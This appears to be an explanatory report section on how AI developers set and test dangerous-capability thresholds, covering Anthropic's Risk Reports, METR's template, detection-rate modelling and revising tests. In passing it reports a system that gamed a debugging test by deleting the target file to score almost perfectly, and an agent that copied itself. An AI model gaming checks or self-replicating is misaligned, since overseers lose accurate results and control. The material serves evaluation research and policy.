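Under version 3.4, Anthropic combines several kinds of evidence to reach its judgement on the research threshold, which it publishes in Risk Reports every three to six months. When it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis, for example in the system card, which describes the model's abilities and tests.

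| Question | How Anthropic can answer it | Who can check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are models improving overall? | Measurement, using scores on many benchmarks | Outsiders, for released models |
| How fast would they improve without help from AI? | Judgement, partly from past trends | Outsiders can dispute it but can't observe it |
| Is AI a plausible cause of any doubling? | Judgement, using internal records | Mainly Anthropic |
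| Could models replace all its research staff at up to about five times the cost? | Judgement, supported by tests and experience | Mainly Anthropic, with some outside testing |

Even the first answer involves a choice of benchmarks, because different sets can show different rates of progress. The second and third answers matter more. A company might double its pace by hiring more people or buying more computers. Anthropic excludes those causes, so it has to estimate what would have happened without AI, which no benchmark measures.

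In September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The figure depends on how Anthropic classified who led each piece of work, and the company noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

The share doesn't show how much faster the research has become. Suppose that Claude leads 26% of the work, measured by the time people would have needed, and does it instantly, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole would then take 74% of the original time, which makes it

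1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35

times as fast. Claude would have to eliminate half of the original time to double the speed. That calculation leaves out the help Claude gives with work that people lead, and any extra experiments that would never have been done without it, so the real effect could be larger. It could also be smaller, because people have to supervise the work and wait for computers. Anthropic itself warns that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

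With a share of 26%, progress could therefore be above or below the threshold. The rise from below 1% in six months is still a reason to repeat the measurement often. As of early October 2026, Anthropic doesn't appear to have declared that the threshold has been crossed.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on each Risk Report. METR's tests of whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic offer some outside evidence, but an outside tester can't easily see how the whole company's pace has changed. Anthropic must obtain a full external review only if it has concluded that a model crosses the research threshold and has removed so much from the public report that a reader couldn't properly assess that conclusion. So if Anthropic wrongly concludes that no model has crossed the threshold, it doesn't have to obtain the review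 that might have found the mistake.

Williams and Freund say Anthropic is in effect "grading its own homework". But they came to view the new policy more favourably, partly because Risk Reports cover some models that the company uses only internally and explain why it went ahead. Those reports give critics more specific claims to dispute than a bare statement that a model is below the threshold.

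Two other checks apply whether or not Anthropic declares the threshold crossed. At least 200 employees receive each Risk Report without redactions and can raise concerns, although version 3.0 of the policy had promised the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on its policy, has been able to request an external review of any Risk Report.

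## Designs that combine broad categories with narrow tests

Anthropic first used a score on five tasks, then moved to a judgement about the pace of research. A developer can combine the two approaches by describing the danger broadly, testing for it narrowly, and explaining in advance why a result on the narrow tests is evidence about the danger.

### From a broad threshold down to a cheap test

Karnofsky paired each of his six tripwires with a limit eval, the hardest test of the capability that evaluators could in principle run and use for decisions within a year or so. In the limit eval for basic biological weapons, the model would have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. This test is too slow and expensive to repeat for every model, so evaluators also need cheaper ones. Karnofsky would accept any test if evaluators can argue that a model must be able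 to pass it to do well on the limit eval.

Let T stand for "the model has the tripwire capability", L for "it does well on the limit eval" and P for "it passes the cheaper test". The design relies on two claims:

if T, then L; and if L, then P.

If a model fails the easier-to-run test, evaluators can infer that it lacks the capability. If it passes, they run a harder test. A model that does well on the limit eval may still lack the capability, because controlled tests are easier than real-world tasks, but evaluators have no practical way to check further. Karnofsky would then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability and act on that assumption.

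The trial that Hong and colleagues ran in 2025 comes close to his limit eval for biology. One of its tasks was assembling DNA. A natural prerequisite for helping with that task is naming the right DNA fragments and reagents, which evaluators could test in an afternoon. The models in the trial would often have failed this test, because they frequently gave participants wrong sequences and reagents. Evaluators who reasoned from this prerequisite would have concluded that the models couldn't get a novice through the task, and so couldn't help with a weapon.

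But participants with the models requested the correct materials about as often as participants without them. Those with the models also had the internet, and presumably many found the right materials there. Suppose a later model is just as bad at naming reagents but far better at explaining everything else. Its users could look up the reagents and complete the trial, so the model would fail the narrow test but do well on the limit eval. The step "if L, then P" would then be false, because the evaluators had missed a way to complete the trial.

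Evaluators can check whether the quicker test is a prerequisite for the limit eval by occasionally running the limit eval on a model that failed the quicker test. If the model does well, the quicker test wasn't a prerequisite. Each trial takes eight weeks, so evaluators will rarely do this.

The claim "if T, then L" can also be false if the limit eval is harder than the real act in some respect. For example, Hong's novices had eight weeks to do work that a determined attacker might spend a year on. Karnofsky suggested studying how novices do with a human expert advising them. The test can detect expert-level help if most of them finish, but if most fail, a model's failure on the same test means very little. Hong's trial had no group with an expert adviser, so we can't tell whether one would have raised the completion rate much above 5%.

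Karnofsky's tripwire for AI research also covers a dramatic speed-up in progress "by any mechanism", so it can catch routes that narrow tests miss. A model with skills quite unlike a researcher's could fail every test based on researchers' jobs, but a developer could still notice the speed-up. The biological tripwire can't work this way, because nobody can test for biological weapons by waiting for the outcome.

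The chain from a broad category to narrow tests makes the category easier to measure, because each quick test has a stated target and evaluators know what to do when a model passes. They still have to work out what every route to harm requires.

### Cheap screening for models behind the frontier

Most developers don't train the most capable models, and running trials like Hong's on a mediocre model would waste money. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template policy for these developers. It has three stages and leaves the exact scores to each developer.

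| Stage | What the developer tests | If the model doesn't stay below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | Ordinary benchmarks in question-answering, mathematics and programming | Full evaluation |
| Pre-hazard | Cheap benchmarks related to weapons, cyberattacks and AI research | Full evaluation |
| Hazardous capability | Difficult tasks close to the danger, or easier prerequisites | Safeguards, or a halt until they are ready |

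A score at or above the limit on any benchmark in the first two stages triggers the full evaluation. The rule can be this strict because a false alarm only leads to some further testing. METR suggests, for example, setting the general limits below the level of the best models of early 2024, presumably because people had used those models widely without a catastrophe.

The developer must also not have specially trained the model on chemical or biological data. This condition partly addresses a weakness of general scores, which predict an untested skill poorly when a developer has trained for that skill. But it covers only two fields, so a company could intensively train a small model to persuade people and still meet the condition, and none of METR's example benchmarks would detect the resulting skill.

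In the full evaluation, the developer looks for tasks that seem necessary for the danger and that the model "robustly" can't do. METR uses "robustly" to mean that the model still fails after the kind of effort a malicious person with its weights might make, including training it for the task, connecting it to useful tools and running several copies together. The developer repeats the evaluation at least every six months, and whenever it trains a model with four times the effective compute of the last one it evaluated.

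The template also has developers publish two scores for each danger. The lower is the score below which they are confident that a model isn't dangerous, and the higher is their best estimate of what a dangerous model would score. If these were 30% and 70%, readers could see that a score of 50% didn't show whether a model was dangerous, and a developer that wanted to draw a firmer conclusion would have to narrow the gap with better evidence.

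This design saves money on weak models, and its general threshold gives some protection against skills that nobody listed. It stops helping as models improve. On one of METR's example benchmarks, a test of biological protocols, OpenAI's 2024 models GPT-4o and o1 scored 20% and 33%, against 38.4% for the average expert. By mid-2025, the best models were outscoring experts on several such tests. METR warns that the template's measures for advanced models may not be adequate for the leading companies. These companies have to rely on prerequisites, which requires knowing the routes.

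### Choosing tests by what the attacker needs

A developer can't write a specific test for every skill in a threat model. Gekker and colleagues recommend concentrating on skills that would make a critical difference to an attacker. They name three kinds: bottleneck skills, skills needed for the hardest parts of the work, and skills that allow an attack on a much larger scale.

What an evaluator can conclude from a failed test depends on which kind of skill it measures:

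- **Bottleneck.** If every route requires the skill, and neither the model nor its user has it, the harm is out of reach.
- **Most difficult part.** An attacker may find a way around it, and the model may still help with everything else. But if attackers can already do the rest, a model that fails here adds little.
- **Scale.** A model that can't defraud ten thousand people may still defraud one. Failure limits the amount of harm and doesn't rule it out.

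Only failure on a true bottleneck proves inability, so an evaluator who treats all three kinds as "critical skills" and is reassured by any failure will sometimes be wrong.

Which skills are bottlenecks also depends on the attacker. Gekker and colleagues' official worried only about insiders. If the official starts to worry about outsiders too, the list will lack a test of researching a target from outside, even though the model hasn't changed.

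Gekker and colleagues want the tests to overlap, so that several measure the same skill in different ways, because any single test can mislead through bad luck or its hidden assumptions about how a model will approach it. They describe a debugging exercise that scored a system on reproducing the contents of a file. The system deleted the file, submitted nothing, and got an almost perfect score. A second test of debugging would probably have exposed this.

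Choosing tests by the role each skill plays in a route to harm makes a narrow list less work to run and more relevant, but it can't make the list complete, because evaluators pick the critical skills from routes they have already thought of.

### How to divide a testing budget

Testers also have to decide how severe a danger to test for. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this choice mathematically, placing all dangers on a single scale of severity. In the model, testers can't see an AI system's true level of danger, and they estimate it as the highest level at which any of their tests detects danger.

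Effort spent on tests at level u produces a detection rate r(u). If a system's true level is y, the chance that testers fail to notice that it has crossed a threshold y* is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

Testers therefore add up the detection rate over all the levels between the threshold and the system's true level. A larger total means they are less likely to miss that the system has crossed the threshold.

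In one illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. The testers have good tests up to level 6 and hardly any above it, where the detection rate is 0.1 per level. If the rate between 5 and 6 is 2, the total for a system at level 10 is 2 + 4 × 0.1 = 2.4, and the chance of missing that the system crossed the threshold is about 9%. If that rate is 0.5, the total is 0.9 and the chance rises to about 41%.

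Tests below level 5 don't affect this calculation. A tester who spends the whole budget on them will closely track a system's approach to the threshold but miss the crossing. If the whole budget goes to severe tests instead, testers will see little sign of danger until a system is already very dangerous, and by then they might have concluded from the lack of warning signs that they could safely spend less.

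Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests for more severe dangers and tests close to the current estimated frontier. They also find that the longer testers wait to build good tests, the more they must invest in a short time for even a moderate chance of detecting danger. For Karnofsky's chain, this means building the limit eval while models still fail the easier-to-run tests. A developer that waits until models pass those tests will have to build the limit eval in a hurry, probably close to a release date.

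The model rests on strong assumptions, and Bova and colleagues say that these are unlikely to hold in practice:

- Every danger fits on one scale, so a system can't be advanced in cyberattacks and harmless in biology.
- Tests never give false alarms.
- Testers know roughly how well they can detect danger at each level.

The model's most important limitation here is its single scale, which leaves out the problem of routes. Every missed danger in the model is at a level that testers neglected, so the model can't represent a kind of danger they hadn't imagined. It also estimates only a lower bound on danger, so it can't show when a reassuring result is reliable. Bova and colleagues give a good reason to split the budget between kinds of test, but they don't say how much each should get because they couldn't work out detection rates for real evaluations.

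### Declaring what a test assumes

Barnett and Thiergart accept that developers will keep using proxy tasks, and want regulators to require developers to list the assumptions behind those tasks publicly. Outside experts would review the justifications for these assumptions. Development would stop if the tests showed too high a chance of danger, if the developer didn't publish the list, or if the reviewers found the justifications inadequate.

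They name ten assumptions, three about an existing model and seven about the next one. The table shows whether they think a developer could justify the main ones.

| Assumption | For misuse by people | For autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every relevant way to cause harm | Perhaps | Much harder |
| A model that fails the proxy can't do the dangerous task | Perhaps | Unclear how |
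| Testers have brought out enough of the model's ability | Perhaps, with better access than attackers have | Unclear how |
| Evaluators have considered the ways the next model could cause harm | Not yet | No |
| Warning signs must appear before the dangerous ability | Not at present | Not at present |
| They will appear early enough to act on | No | No |

The last two matter for any developer that relies on a safety buffer, because one underlying improvement might produce both a dangerous ability and the sign meant to warn of it at the same time.

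Publishing assumptions takes little extra work, because a developer should already know why it trusts its tests. Barnett and Thiergart would also let it withhold details that might help an attacker. Publication could help considerably, because critics can challenge a specific claim more easily than a general assurance. For example, if a developer had stated that every replicating agent must install its own weights, anyone who saw an OpenClaw agent copy itself with a few text files could have told the developer that its assumption was false.

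Deciding whether to halt work requires an estimate of the risk. Suppose a halt would cost $1 billion in delayed benefits and might prevent a catastrophe costing $100 billion. The halt is worth its cost if it has more than a 1% chance of preventing the catastrophe, but a reviewer who finds an assumption unjustified has not estimated that chance. If such a finding were enough to require a halt, a strict reviewer would have to stop work on every advanced agent, however small the risk.

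They could fairly reply that a rule without a penalty would let a developer admit that its tests prove nothing and carry on. But their paper contains a penalty milder than a halt, which is that developers without justified assumptions shouldn't use evaluations to argue that a system is safe. Such a developer would lose its inability argument and would have to show that its safeguards are good enough for a model that may have the dangerous ability. This seems the better rule for most cases, with a halt reserved for developers that have neither a sound inability argument nor adequate safeguards.

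Declaration shows outsiders where a list may be incomplete, so they can look for any missing routes. It doesn't by itself make broad categories easier to measure or narrow lists more complete.

### Changing the tests after a bad result

All of these designs will need revision, because people will find new routes to harm and old tests will become too easy for newer models. In its 2024 protocol, METR recommended that when a model crosses an early, deliberately cautious threshold, the developer should often pause and build better tests before adding safeguards it might not need. METR also warned that the developer may then be under intense pressure to write tests that give the result it wants, and will have ample opportunity to do so.

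Replacing tests that a model fails can lead a team to clear a dangerous model, even if the team is honest. Suppose that a dangerous model has a 20% chance of looking safe on any one test. If a team tries five versions, believing each time that the last one was flawed, the chance that the model will look safe on at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, assuming the versions' errors are independent. Bova and colleagues describe a similar problem, which they call "motivated reasoning", in which people dismiss an early warning as a false alarm and then spend their effort justifying the dismissal, especially when a deadline is close.

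A developer should have to produce stronger evidence to remove a test or raise its limit than to add a test. Those first two changes may let through a model that the old rule would have stopped, although a developer may have good reason to make them, since some tests are broken. Adding a test for a newly discovered route can't weaken an inability argument if a model has to stay below the limit on every test, as in the first two stages of METR's template. If the developer averages the scores, however, adding tests that the model fails can weaken the argument by lowering the average.

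Under METR's template, a committee must approve every change at least two weeks before it takes effect, and the developer keeps a public record of changes with links to earlier versions. Such a record would have shown when Anthropic replaced the five placeholder tasks in its 2023 policy. However, the public learns of a change only when the developer adopts it, so outsiders can object but can't prevent it.

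Recent practice protects individual tests somewhat better. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial and their statistical plan before they learned which group each participant was in. They later added a pooled analysis, which they reported alongside the original result so that readers can give it less weight. A developer that replaces a test could similarly publish the model's scores on both the old and new versions.

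Gupta and colleagues set numerical cut-offs for each kind of weapon. After their study, they gave the highest priority to finding out why the model had helped with radiological plans, reducing that help, and testing again. Keeping the cut-off the same for the second test would let evaluators attribute a lower score to a change in the model rather than in the standard.

Bova and colleagues suggest registering new tests together with predictions of the results to expect if the current estimate of danger is right and if it is too low. A team that has written down what would prove it wrong will find a bad result harder to explain away. Gekker and colleagues advise estimating, when designing a set of tests, how long it will remain useful. A developer could use that estimate to fix a date for revision, so that a bad result doesn't determine when the tests change.

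Developers' own policies are looser. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that uses Google DeepMind's term for thresholds and says the developer "may" test more often or adjust its alert levels if rapid progress makes its safety buffer inadequate. Tying revisions to the pace of progress is sensible because the reason for a change then doesn't depend on one awkward result, but "may" leaves the developer free to do nothing. The assessment gave the developer 24% for monitoring its models and comparing the results with preset thresholds.

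A broad threshold can also make it safer to revise the tests, as long as the threshold itself stays fixed. If the threshold is whether a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, reviewers can judge whether a proposed biology test measures this better than the old one. If the threshold were just a score on the old test, they would have no separate standard for comparing the two.
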